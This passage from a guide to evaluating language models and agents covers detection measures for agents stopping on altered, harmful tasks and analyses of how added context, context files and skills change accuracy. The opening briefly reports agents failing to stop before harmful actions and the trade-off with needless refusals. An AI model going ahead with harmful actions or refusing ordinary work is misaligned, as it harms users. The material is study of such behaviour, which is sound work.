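where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the agent distinguishes the versions better, and a higher c means that it leans towards going ahead. An agent that stops on 80 percent of altered tasks and 20 percent of ordinary ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. One that stops on 64 and 9 percent has almost the same d′, 1.70, but a c of 0.49. It tells the tasks apart just as well and needs more evidence before it stops.

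GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have similar d′ values (1.78 and 1.73) but different c values (0.47 and 0.01). GPT-5.5 therefore fails to stop more often mostly because its threshold is different. A developer might shift that threshold with an instruction, but the model would then also refuse needlessly more often.

These scores also depend on what the evaluator counts as a success. In 17.8 percent of runs on altered tasks, the agent did not take the harmful action but never said that it was stopping or why. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because it leaves the user with nothing to act on. Counting it as a success would raise Kimi K2.5's score on altered tasks from 52.1 to 90.6 percent.

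Chance also affects which items count as showing the capability. When Liu and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 three times, its result changed between runs on 23 percent of ordinary tasks and 37 percent of altered ones.

Lucky guesses on the recognition test have a similar effect. Suppose the dietitian's model chooses the safer of two menus for 80 drugs out of 100, then writes safe menus for 50 of those 80 and for 5 of the other 20. It seems to fail on 30 of the 80 drugs it understands, or 37.5 percent. But if its 20 wrong choices were guesses, it probably also guessed right about 20 times. If it writes safe menus for 5 of those 20 lucky guesses as well, it understands 60 drugs and fails on 15 of them, or 25 percent. Testing several pairs of menus for each drug, and counting only the drugs on which the model chooses correctly nearly every time, would remove most of this error.

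## Find out why added context makes answers worse

Suppose the dietitian's model plans sound menus when given only the patient's details and the request, but fails to account for vitamin K when ten pages of recipes separate the two. Context doesn't change the model's weights, so if a model reliably answers correctly without some context and wrongly with it, the model has the knowledge and the context interfered with using it.

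"Reliably" has to mean across several runs, since answers also change by chance. Five right answers without the context followed by five wrong ones with it are good evidence that the context made the difference. If it made no difference and the success rate were p, that sequence would have a probability of p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is never above 1 in 1,024. The evaluator should then remove the context and run the question five more times, in case the model or its settings changed in the meantime.

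Jang and colleagues deliberately caused such a drop. While their model was completing statements about fictional capitals, they replaced its internal state just before the answer with its state from the list-style request that it couldn't answer. Accuracy fell from 99.7 to 2.3 percent, although the weights hadn't changed.

The inference fails if the instructions change along with the context, as they did in Canedo's retracted comparison. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model was about six points more accurate without documents than with retrieved ones, but only the prompt with documents included an instruction to answer from them alone. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs with off-topic documents.

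### Harm that the average hides

Context can rescue some items and harm others, and the score shows only the difference. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. On one benchmark, the passage raised the accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5 by 0.1 points but changed 9.0 percent of its answers. When there are only two possible answers, every change is either a rescue or a harm, so

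rescued + harmed = 9.0

rescued − harmed = 0.1

and the passage harmed about 4.5 percent of the items. The model always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

When added context does mostly harm, a model loses many more correct answers than it gains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received complete evidence for each question, and in one condition they also received a confident wrong answer. With the wrong answer added, the model Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained 18.

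Context can only harm answers that were right without it, so the harm rate should be calculated over those answers alone. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measured the harm from stored notes this way. Notes that contained the answer turned 12.5 percent of right answers wrong, compared with 14.5 percent for notes paired with a random task. The first figure is based on only 16 cases, too few to detect any harm rate below 44 percent, so it doesn't show that notes containing the answer are harmless.

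A very high baseline limits how much harm an average can hide. On the control tasks in *TILES* (2026), a test of business tasks, models had all the information they needed and scored about 96 percent. Adding retrieved documents changed the score by 0.5 points. Only about 4 percent of the answers were wrong without the documents, so the documents can have corrected at most that many and made at most about 3.5 percent wrong.

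### What replaced the right answer

An evaluator should read the items where added context made the answers worse before looking for a cause. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) has a good method for this. For each question whose score changed a lot, it pairs right answers from the better condition with wrong answers from the worse one, then uses GPT-5.5 to classify the error in each pair.

When a wrong answer in the context makes a model fail, the model often doesn't repeat that answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gpt-oss failed on 67 of the 468 questions it otherwise got right when a user insisted on a wrong answer. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of those cases. It declined to answer in 34, and in the other 14 it gave a different wrong answer or a reply without a single answer.

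Format errors can cause the largest drops. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, asked six models 198 graduate-level science questions after up to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. When the instructions appeared only at the start, followed by questions and answers on subjects such as law and history, Gemini Flash's score fell from 47.6 to 12.8 percent. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25 percent, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the drop to 12.8. The researchers found that the biggest problem was that models often drifted from the required format, so the grading program couldn't extract their answers.

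Repeating the instructions just before the question brought Gemini Flash's score back up to 43.8 percent. GPT-4o's score had fallen from 52.4 to 35.5 percent and recovered to 51.0 percent. Ordinary chat lowered scores much less when the instructions came after it. At the two longest lengths, the six models lost between 3.5 and 13 percent of their original scores.

### Length without distraction

Long contexts usually contain distracting material, and the model has to find the relevant part. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both difficulties by putting everything needed to solve a problem at the start, the question at the end, and filler between them. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000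 exam problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2 percent.

The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, scores still fell by at least 7 points on every task. In one example, the model correctly restated that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, then answered that it didn't have the value of x2.

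They next masked the filler so the network couldn't read it. The evidence and question were the same as in the short version but 30,000 positions further apart. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
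| Multiple-choice exams | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Short programs | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Masking rules out distraction as the cause, but not the distance between the evidence and the question. To control for distance, another experiment placed the blanks before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. But the model could attend to those blanks, so no single condition removed both distraction and distance. The experiments do establish that a model can lose accuracy even when it has all the evidence and no other meaningful text competes with that evidence.

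Larger models of the time had smaller losses. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. An evaluator should therefore measure the effect on the model being tested by replacing the real context with neutral text of equal length.

Du and colleagues' remedy also works as a test. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers in a new conversation that contains only the recited evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also raised the score from 70.6 to 76.2 percent with no essays, so some of the gain comes from restating the problem rather than shortening the input. If this procedure corrects an answer, the model can find the evidence and reason from it, and failed only when it had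 to do both in the long context.

### Text that distracts

Shi and colleagues (2023) showed that a single irrelevant sentence in a school mathematics problem can lower a model's accuracy. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five open models with at most 8 billion weights. In one of their examples, a model has to continue "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how text placed before this prompt changed the score of the token "Berlin".

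| Text placed first | Change in score |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

At a temperature of 1, a drop of 2.3 in the score for "Berlin" makes it about ten times less likely relative to any token whose score stays the same. The longer sentence about computers hurt nearly as much as the false statement about Munich. The sentence about France helped, probably because it served as an example of the task, so text on another subject isn't always a distractor.

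Kukreja and colleagues measured the model's information about Germany at the word "Germany" and found that the irrelevant text left it effectively unchanged. Later in the computation, some attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. They then passed on more information related to computers and less support for "Berlin". The weaker support accounted for most of the direct loss.

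The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy on four question-answering and mathematics tasks. Replacing the internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the distractor recovered 97.6 percent of it on average, but that run was already heading for the undistracted answer. Blocking about ten attention heads from reading the distractor recovered 57 percent, which is better evidence of unused knowledge because the intervention supplied nothing from a successful run.

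Some models stay accurate with far more distractors than others. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to four-step deductions. Most models stayed accurate with 32 added rules, and Qwen3.5 9B made no errors with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model scored only 65 percent with 64. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), by contrast, finds reasoning models and agents highly fragile in noisy contexts. To find which passage makes the answer worse, the evaluator can replace each passage in turn with neutral text.

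### The position of the evidence

Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from either end. Some newer models still have this weakness. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems at different points in 8,000 tokens of text, with 50 problems per condition. Kimi K2.5 solved 40 percent of the problems placed in the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 percent and a Qwen model 4 percent.

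A second copy of the problem in the middle raised Kimi to 92 percent and MiMo to 70 percent but left Qwen at 4 percent. A second copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their scores with the problem at the end only. The copy added no information, so these models could evidently do the mathematics. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully restored the scores of only two of the four models examined and left the others 10 and 12 points short. Greater length therefore seems to lower scores somewhat even when the problem is moved.

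The experiment moved the whole task, so some models may have failed to identify which text they had to answer. To test the position of the evidence alone, an evaluator should keep the question at the end and shuffle the documents above it.

Training can reduce a model's weakness at using passages in the middle of its context, so a result for one model or version may not hold for the next. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts made Hunyuan-A13B considerably better at predicting answers from these passages.

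### False text and true text that doesn't apply

A true passage can still lead a model to the wrong answer. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions, such as one about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. A true passage that doesn't apply might give the wage for 2016. The matching false passage would give the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015, so both point to the same wrong option. The researchers tested six open models (8 to 32 billion weights, no thinking) and counted only questions that each model had answered correctly without a passage.

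| Passages supplied | Answers switched to the wrong option they supported |
|---|---|
| True but for another time, place or subject | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| Correct passage with the true one that doesn't apply | 0.9% |
| Correct passage, then the false one | 3.9% |
| False passage, then the correct one | 38.1% |

One model, OLMo 2 13B, raised the 29.3 percent average considerably by switching 72.8 percent of the time, while the other five averaged 20.6 percent. Lucky guesses also raised the figures. In a subset of 200 questions, the researchers counted only those that a model answered correctly under three different orders of the options. This reduced the switching rate from 27.7 to 18.4 percent for true passages and from 71.1 to 55.3 percent for false ones. A single correct answer without context is therefore too weak a baseline for claiming that added context does harm.

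Added context may make answers worse because models fail to detect that a passage is about the wrong year. When asked separately whether such a passage applied to the question, they correctly answered no only 62.4 percent of the time. But they still chose the wrong option in 20.3 percent of the cases where they had correctly rejected the passage.

The effect of passage order also needs careful interpretation. The question came before the passages in these prompts, so the first passage was also the closest to the question. Moving the question to the end would show whether being first or being close to the question matters.

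### When the text contradicts stored knowledge

A model is sometimes right to follow a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, a user who supplies this year's prices wants the model to use them. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, therefore kept the facts constant and varied what the task required. They first identified claims that a model made consistently across several wordings, such as that ejected boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the claim, contradicted it plausibly (the gravity of Mars made the grooves) or contradicted it absurdly (an alien dance party made them).

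When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, the contradictions had little effect. When the task was to ignore the passage and answer from the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 percent with an absurd one. When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its knowledge. Stored knowledge and supplied text can therefore each interfere with the model's use of the other.

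The fall from 89.2 to 33.7 percent probably overstates the harm, because the agreeing passage can help the model find the answer. A run with no passage would be a better baseline. Some of the "wrong" answers are also defensible, because the plausible contradictions came from questions with more than one acceptable answer. Even so, the model did not follow the instruction to use its own knowledge.

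Sun, Bai and Dredze also added explanations to the plausible contradictions, which made the passages longer. To control for length, they repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with explanations. The explanations made models depart from their own knowledge much more than the repetition did, so length alone can't account for the effect.

The same conflict can affect grading. In one example, GPT-4o had to check whether a reply to "Can you treat a toothache at home?" matched the reference answer, "Yes". The reply agreed but repeated dangerous advice from the passage, such as applying motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful. Evaluators who use a model as the judge should check by hand whether the judge caused an apparent drop.

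### Correct but partial information

Correct information can help with one kind of item and hurt with another. *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if an image contradicts real-world facts, as a film poster does if it credits an actor who wasn't in the film. Each real image has an altered copy, and the model must classify both correctly to score. The researchers gave an agent built on Qwen3-VL 8B different parts of the answer. The table covers images where the relevant fact is explicit, images where the model must first identify what the image shows, and all images together.

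| Information supplied | Fact explicit | Subject must be identified | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 10.4% | 18.5% |
| Name of the subject | 22.6% | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Feature to check | 25.9% | 38.5% | 31.9% |
| Evidence about the fact | 36.5% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| All three | 69.2% | 74.2% | 74.9% |

Naming the subject more than doubled the score when the obstacle was identifying it, but lowered the score by 2.7 points when the fact was already explicit. The name may have led the agent to check other facts about the subject, or the drop may be due to chance, since it amounts to about 7 of 281 pairs.

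An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the name simply helped. The three pieces together also did far better than any one alone. So if a partial fact lowers a score, the evaluator should supply the rest before concluding that the information is harmful.

### A shift towards "no"

Context can also make one answer more likely whatever the question. In their study of images, Wang, Yao and colleagues measured this with the same margin between "yes" and "no" that Villuri and colleagues used in their logic test. They found that irrelevant text changed the margin in a fairly regular way:

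margin with text ≈ a × margin without text + b

For LLaVA on questions about whether an object was present, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. Suppose a picture contains a dog and, without the text, the model's margin for "yes" is 1.5, a probability of about 82 percent. Adding the text changes the margin to 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05, or about −0.2, so the answer becomes "no". The answer stays "yes" only if the margin without the text is above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9. Answers the model gave with high confidence therefore mostly stayed the same.

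Reversing the formula tests whether the added text destroyed any information. Irrelevant text described as possibly related to the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy on the same kind of question from 86.1 to 78.0 percent. Subtracting b and dividing by a, with both values estimated from other items, raised accuracy to 84.6 percent. As in the logic test, moving the cut-off between the two answers was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

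The line introducing added text can affect answers more than the text does. On one benchmark, unrelated passages changed 4.3 percent of Qwen2-VL 7B's answers, but 42.0 percent when a line before them called them "possibly related to the image". An evaluator who sees more "no" answers after adding context should check how the prompt labels the added material and include equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are yes and no.

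### Judges that ignored irrelevant text

Irrelevant text hardly affects some models. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether user requests were safe. Some requests contained recent slang or events, and the researchers supplied explanations of these terms. The correct explanations improved performance on requests with new terms. As a control, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each request came with one written for another, which caused no notable fall in overall performance.

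Some verdicts changed even though the average stayed stable. On a multilingual set of requests, the judges kept more than 70 percent of their verdicts when they received an explanation, whether relevant or not. They changed more verdicts when a request contained rare words, and some judges changed far more than others. A matched retry would show how many of these changes were due to chance.

The judges also made too little use of relevant text. When the researchers changed the definition of an unsafe request, about 15 percent of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5 percent did. A model that ignores irrelevant text may make little use of any added text, so a robustness test should also include text that ought to change the answer.

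### From the pattern to the next test

The table lists what an evaluator might see when context lowers a score, and which change to try next. More than one row can apply.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The grading program can't read many of the new answers | The model lost track of the required format | Repeat the instructions just before the question |
| Neutral text of equal length does as much harm as the real context | Length | Shorten the context, or have the model recite the evidence and answer in a new conversation |
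| Neutral text does little harm and the real context does a lot | Distracting content | Replace one passage at a time with neutral text |
| Answers change when the same passages come in a different order | Position | Restate the evidence just before the question |
| Wrong answers match something in the text | False text, text that doesn't apply, or a conflict with stored knowledge | Correct that statement alone, and say which source the answer should come from |
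| One class of item improves and another gets worse | Partial information | Supply the missing facts, and score the classes separately |
| Answers move towards "no", or towards one option, whatever the question | A shift in answer preference | Reword the questions so that the right answers are reversed, or fit a new cut-off |
| The average is stable but many answers change | Harm and rescue cancel out, or chance | Run a matched retry and count both |
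| The answer stays wrong after the context is removed again | An unstable item, or a change in the model or settings | Repeat the default prompt before blaming the context |

Shortening the context can give misleading results if it removes something the answer needs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns against cutting the middle just because models use it poorly, since the evidence may be there. The evaluator should mark the relevant passages first and cut only around them. Restating the evidence closer to the question changes both how many times the model sees it and where it appears. Putting the second copy in the middle instead, as in the test with mathematics problems, helps separate the effect of repetition from the effect of position.

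For the dietitian's model, suppose the evaluator generates 20 menus in each condition. The request alone gives 18 safe menus, the request with ten pages of recipes gives 6, and the request with neutral text of the same length gives 16. The difference between 6 and 16 has a p-value of about 0.004, so the content of the recipes causes most of the drop. Repeating "The patient takes warfarin" after the recipes gives 15 safe menus, and removing the recipes again gives 18. The model evidently knows how to plan for warfarin, and the dietitian can fix most of the problem by stating the patient's details after the recipes.

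## Measure whether manuals and notes help agents

The recipes in the dietitian's prompt hindered the model, but people usually add text to a model's context because they expect it to help. Programmers who use coding agents often put a context file, such as AGENTS.md, in their project. It typically describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which tools to use, and the agent receives it with every task. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts and templates, which an agent can load when it gets such a job.

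Running the same tasks with and without a manual or notes tests whether the agent was failing because it lacked information. A coding agent can also learn about a project by reading its files, so it lacks information only if that information is neither in its weights nor in anything it reads. If the manual or notes make no difference, the agent may already have had the information, the text may not contain what the failed tasks needed, or the agent may lack the skill to use it.

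### A small drop that others read as harm

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which covers popular Python projects, and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a model-written one. On the new tasks, it also attempted each task once with the developers' file.

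Model-written files lowered average success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37). Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). The table shows the percentage of the 138 new tasks that each agent solved.

| Agent's model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
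| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

Over 552 attempts in each condition, the agents solved 10 fewer tasks with model-written files than with no files, and 13 more with developer-written ones. The Sonnet agent solved 11 fewer with model-written files, while the other three together solved one more. If model-written files made no difference, about 37 percent of such experiments would still produce a gap at least as large as this 2-point drop.

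The abstract of the first version, from February 2026, stated that context files "tend to reduce task success rates". The current version describes the effects as marginal and not statistically significant. But Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, cites the study as finding that both developer-written and model-written files reduce success. Developer-written files had a small positive effect even in the first version. For model-written files, the citation presents as an established harm a difference that chance could easily produce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) more accurately lists the study as a "null or conflicting result".

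The evidence on cost is much stronger. Model-written files raised the cost per task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on the new tasks, and both increases were statistically significant. The agents were evidently following the files, since they used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, but didn't reach the relevant code any sooner. Removing the testing instructions from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks from 47 to 37 cents, with little change in the success rate (68.1 against 66.7 percent, p = 0.80).

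### Why "not significant" differs from "no effect"

A result may fail to reach significance because there is no effect or because the experiment was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps to tell these apart. For model-written files on the new tasks, the 95 percent interval, calculated back from the p-value of 0.37, is roughly −6 to +2 points, so the data are compatible with no effect, a small benefit, or a loss large enough to matter to a developer.

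Equivalence testing can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no test can confirm that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that the researcher first sets bounds using the smallest effect worth caring about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients begin to feel "slightly better" at a difference of about 9 millimetres. A trial that rules out differences of 9 millimetres or more shows that two treatments are practically equivalent, even if it can't rule out a difference of 2 millimetres.

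The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. With d for the observed difference, SE for its standard error and δ for the smallest effect of interest, both of these have to hold at the 5 percent level:

(d + δ) / SE > 1.645

(δ − d) / SE > 1.645

The first test rules out a loss of δ or more, and the second rules out a gain of δ or more. This is the same as requiring the 90 percent interval to lie entirely between −δ and +δ.

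For the model-written files, d is about −1.8 points before rounding and SE is about 2.0, so the 90 percent interval runs from about −5 to +1.5. A team that would only act on a change of 10 points could call the two conditions equivalent, but one that cares about 3 points would need more tasks to tell. The team has to choose the margin δ before it sees the data, because otherwise it can pick one that fits the result.

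### What 17 tasks can support

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used equivalence testing on a much smaller set of tasks. Two agents attempted tasks from three Python projects under three conditions: no context file, the full file in every prompt, or a set of topic pages that the agent could open as needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 had 17. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times per condition, for a total of 288 runs.

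Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs with no file and 55.6 percent in each of the other conditions. Codex passed 58.8 percent with no file, 56.9 percent with the full file and 52.9 percent with the topic pages. The equivalence analysis put every difference below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex.

These bounds look tighter than 17 tasks should allow, and Khatri warns against treating them as a well-powered claim of equivalence. On most tasks, an agent passed every run or failed every run, whatever the condition. Each of these tasks adds a difference of zero, which narrows the interval, but many were too easy or too hard for a context file to change the result.

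In Khatri's simulations, the design, with 17 tasks and three attempts each, would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57 percent of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80 percent of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri concludes that extra attempts barely help, but they seem to help with larger effects. Going from three attempts to ten raised the simulated chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13 to 58 percent.

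A result like this makes it unlikely that these files turn most failures into successes, but it can't distinguish a 5-point gain from a 5-point loss. On four tasks that Codex sometimes passed, where a file had more room to help, Khatri reports 58 percent success without a file (7 of 12 runs) and 42 percent with one (5 of 12). These are too few runs to tell us much.

Tasks of the right difficulty are hard to find because difficulty depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks both agents tried, 6 were borderline for one agent but not the other. An evaluator should therefore screen tasks separately for each agent, then compare the conditions on new attempts.

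### Missing skill or missing project knowledge

Small studies can still be useful if someone reads the failures. Khatri examined cases where the agent's code failed only one to four of the hidden tests, because one more piece of information might have been enough to fix them. In one, the agent wrote an entire new compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, the code needed to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent made it retry after a rejection. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the project.

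Khatri then reran two of these tasks with both agents under all three conditions, for 36 runs in total. Codex failed all 18 of its runs, and Claude Code failed every run of one task, with or without the files. On the other, the token task, Claude Code passed two of three runs without a file, one of three with the full file and none of three with the topic pages.

I think this supports a narrower conclusion, that the existing files didn't contain what these tasks needed. The compiler bug does look like missing skill. But one sentence, "refresh the token before it expires", might have fixed the other failure, and a project file could contain that kind of design rule. The evaluator could add that sentence and rerun the task. If the agent still failed, the case for missing skill would be much stronger.

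One of the files gave an agent information it lacked, a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, but this didn't improve the score. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the warning in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the topic pages. Attempts took about 24 percent less time with either form of context. The comparison rests on five tasks at most, and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, but it is a reason to record time and cost as well as success.

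### Skills that experts wrote

Skills have produced much larger gains. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on 87 tasks in eight fields, with three attempts per condition. Skills written by people and checked by reviewers raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering.

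The 16.6-point average gain estimates how much good skills help on tasks where skills matter. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the top quarter for quality. A team that installs an ordinary skill for ordinary work can expect a smaller gain.

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation. They wrote ten tasks for each of 98 public software engineering skills and had four agents try every task with and without the skill. The average share of checks passed was 76.6 percent without the skill and 76.9 percent with it. The difference wasn't significant for 92 of the skills, which Han and colleagues label "Ineffective", though they note that this doesn't mean the effect was zero. The results for the other six also need caution, because chance alone would make about five of 98 tests significant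 at the 5 percent level.

On SkillsBench, agents did worse on 13 of the 87 tasks when given skills. Li and colleagues read the records of these runs and found three recurring problems. Some skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, as in a cruise-control problem. Others replaced an approach that already worked well, as in translating Python into Scala. The rest directed the agent to a tool or format it couldn't debug. These explanations are plausible, but the drops were small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs. Some of the 13 drops would probably disappear if the tasks were rerun under the same conditions.

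The largest gains are too big to be due to chance, but even these don't prove that the models lacked the knowledge. In one task, agents had to identify stations at risk of flooding from records of river flow. They passed 1 of 54 runs without the skill and 37 of 54 with it. The skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard method of the US Geological Survey, and explained how to calculate it. Models may well have read about this method in training, so the skill may have helped them recall it rather than given them new knowledge.

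### Notes the model writes for itself

Self-written notes seem to offer a way to tell these possibilities apart. If the knowledge is in the weights, a model should be able to write it down and then use it, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited from a list of facts it had recalled while thinking. If the model's own notes don't help but an expert's do, the expert's notes seem to have supplied something the model lacked.

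Li and colleagues ran this test on three of the combinations. In one session, the agent read the task and, without solving it, wrote skills for that type of work. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
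| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Scores with self-written skills were 8 to 12 points lower than with none. Missing knowledge alone can't explain this, because an agent with useless notes still has all the knowledge it had without them.

The records of individual runs suggest other causes. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned its notes. In one Claude Code run, the agent produced a correct 3D file during the note-writing session but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. It then used up the attempt writing notes. In another case, the notes listed a scan's measurements as millimetres, and the agent relied on them and gave an answer that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The expert skill included a warning against that assumption, though the benchmark's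 maintainers later changed the test to also accept millimetres.

Li and colleagues picked these runs for their extreme results, so we can't tell from them how common each problem was. Notes that an agent never opens should not change its score, so something else must have differed between the conditions to produce the 11-point drop.

Figures from October 2026 show a much smaller gap. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 83 of the SkillsBench tasks five times each, using Codex with GPT-6 Luna.

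| Skills supplied | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Written by the agent before it solves the task | 42.9% |
| Written and revised after feedback from trial runs | 60.7% |

Expert skills still raised the pass rate by 10.9 points. Self-written skills lowered it by 2.6 points, or 11 runs out of 415, which could easily be chance. The absolute pass rates aren't comparable with those of SkillsBench, because Tao and colleagues count any positive score as a pass, while Li and colleagues require every check to succeed.

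The last row makes it hard to treat poor first drafts as evidence of missing knowledge. An agent using the same model wrote notes, studied attempts that used them, and revised them, trying at most four versions per skill. The resulting notes did better than notes written by people. The model could therefore write useful notes, but it may not have known everything in them at the start, because some of the information may have come from the trial runs, such as which output format the checker rejected.

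An evaluator can still use self-written notes to test for stored knowledge if the test removes these other causes. The model should write the notes from the task description alone, with no access to the working environment, so that they can only come from its weights. The evaluator should then check whether the notes contain the key step from the expert's skill, and put them directly into the context instead of waiting for the agent to open them. The second session should also have the same budget as an attempt without notes. If the notes include the right flood distribution and the agent then succeeds, it had the knowledge and didn't use it by default. If they leave the distribution out, the model may lack the fact or may not have realised that it mattered, so the evaluator should next ask about it directly.

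### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they left different amounts of room for improvement. In about a third of the comparisons by Han and colleagues, the agent passed every check both with and without the skill. But in slightly more than a third, the agent failed some checks and the skill changed nothing, so easy tasks only partly explain why the skill often made no difference.

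How much of the text was new to the agent probably matters more. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the projects and reran three of the agents. Model-written files then raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files, which suggests that the model-written files had mostly been repeating what the agent could read elsewhere. That gain is about the same size as the 2.4-point difference that wasn't significant, so it deserves the same caution. Bakal argues that agents mainly lack private company knowledge, such as deployment procedures, which tests on public projects can't measure. This is plausible, but the evidence is a survey of 67 engineers, not a comparison of agents with and without that knowledge.

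A text can also help or hurt by conflicting with what the agent would otherwise do. In the study by Han and colleagues, a skill for the configuration library Viper raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 percentage points. Without the skill, agents in half the runs wrote their own code instead of using the library the task expected. A skill for asynchronous Python lowered the share by 17.0 points because agents copied its templates even where the task gave different instructions, such as where to put files.

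The layout of a text may matter as well as its content. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks in two layouts with the same information. GPT-5.4 passed 29.0 percent of runs without a skill, 42.0 percent with everything in one file, and 46.1 percent with a short main file that pointed to others. The difference between the layouts has an interval of about −2 to +10 points, so it may be zero. The agent opened more of the material in the multi-file layout, 3.9 files or other resources per run instead of 1.2.

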